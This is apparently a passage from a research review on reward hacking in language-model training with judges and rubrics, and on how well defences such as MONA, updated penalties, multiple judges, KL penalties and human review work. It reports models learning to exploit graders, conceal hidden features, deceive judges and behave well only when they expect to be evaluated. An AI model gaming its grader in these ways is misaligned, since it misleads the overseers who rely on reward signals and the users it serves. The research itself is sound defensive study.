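MONA loses much of the benefit of training on whole trajectories. In the Cambridge hotel example, the overseer would have to predict that asking which city the user means is better than guessing. Lang and colleagues' teachers did much worse when they learned from predictions of this kind than from whole lessons. MONA would also rule out surprising strategies like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. They intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

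The overseer also can't avoid the problem by looking at what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden use of nationality came back. *CollabLLM* and REFUEL have the same weakness because they both score a message by continuing the conversation. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot became more honest when customers saw the outcome before judging, so judging by outcomes can reduce deception in a single message but make multi-step hacking easier. A compromise worked in a small grid world with imprecise approval. The agent had to look a few steps ahead to do the task well, and for a range of lookahead lengths it did so without hacking.

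MONA doesn't stop hacks that need only one step, such as flattery or Liu and colleagues' fake refusals.

### Learning to side with the grader

A model could also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model acts exactly like one that aims to do the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with those two preferences swapped.

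They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference comes from it breaking the promise less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

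The same tendency grew during the run in a set of coding tests about style, although its strength varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

None of these models was trained with a judge that evaluates conversations, so it's uncertain how far the result applies here. If it does, a new rubric may change the model's prediction of what the judge rewards without making it more inclined to help the user. The model would then behave well only when it predicted that a judge would evaluate the conversation.

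### How well the defences work

One remedy is to update the judge as the policy finds its errors, but a single update doesn't seem to be enough. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on its original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 showing the exploits they had found, then trained a new policy against it. The new policy hacked the retrained reward model too, mostly in different ways. Retraining had barely changed the reward model's accuracy on its test set, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

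Updating the penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies and could list one new pattern that the reward model seemed to favour wrongly. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each listed pattern in a reply. The counsellor finished at 3.80 on MindEval, compared with 3.37 without the penalties, and its scores also stayed high in the multi-turn version. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, but the gap was larger when Kimi K3 graded it (4.06 against 3.54).

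Simulated users need similar treatment. Gul and colleagues found that several badly chosen rewards for naturalness made their simulator less natural than having no such reward. They credit constantly retraining their detector with preventing this. But updates can only correct for hacking that is detected. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and the judge may end up with a form of hacking that is harder to detect, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did.

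Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80% if they all make the same errors. But judges' errors seem to overlap a lot. When Wong and colleagues trained a coding model with a judge that penalised cheating, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. They also simulated a judge that was right only 70% of the time but erred at random, and it worked at least as well as more accurate real judges. A trainer should therefore choose judges whose errors overlap little, as well as considering their accuracy.

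A stronger judge also reduces exploitation, but doesn't eliminate it. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge checked single medical answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge said the policy had newly met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge.

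But even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, models that graded the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained policy's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria mostly rewarded completeness, and a better judge can't make up for what they omit. Liu and colleagues' policy also learned to deceive this same stronger judge after many hundreds of steps, so the judge might be exploited here too if training ran longer.

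Varying the rubric has produced smaller gains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best, raising a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. The choice of tasks may matter more. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation requires hard problems. In *LOGIGEN*, a more random simulated user helped by leaving fewer fixed quirks to learn.

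Fixed checks stop only the exploits they are designed to detect. A program that looks up whether a booking exists would catch an assistant that lies about the booking, but not one that talks the user out of making it. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited first, the model exploited another pattern instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

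There is little evidence that KL penalties prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues found that adding one didn't prevent it, and Wong and colleagues' models hacked despite one. The size of the penalty helps explain these results. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 replies, a model that always produces it receives a penalty of β × ln 1,000, which is 0.69 with β = 0.1 but only 0.07 with β = 0.01. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the exploit can easily gain more reward than the smaller penalty removes. A larger β would block the exploit, but it would also block good behaviour that is equally rare under the reference policy.

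Stopping training early takes little effort and recovers some of the lost performance, if the trainer has a measure that the policy isn't trained on. Baldo and colleagues' counsellor peaked before training ended, and the reward model's score didn't show when. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They compared how the policy answers with and without the rubric in its prompt, and the difference stopped shrinking at about the time real improvement stopped.

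Having people read the outputs is the best-supported way to find exploits that deceive several judges, and it is how Liu and colleagues found theirs. Human labels used to check a judge also have to come from cases that the developer didn't use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which covers automatic prompt rewriting rather than reinforcement learning, describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

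Human reviewers can also miss problems. Someone reading a single rewritten loan application would not suspect that its tone conveyed the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this by changing the nationality and rerunning the model. A reviewer could test conversations the same way, changing one detail about the user, such as how gullible they seem, and checking whether the assistant's advice changes.
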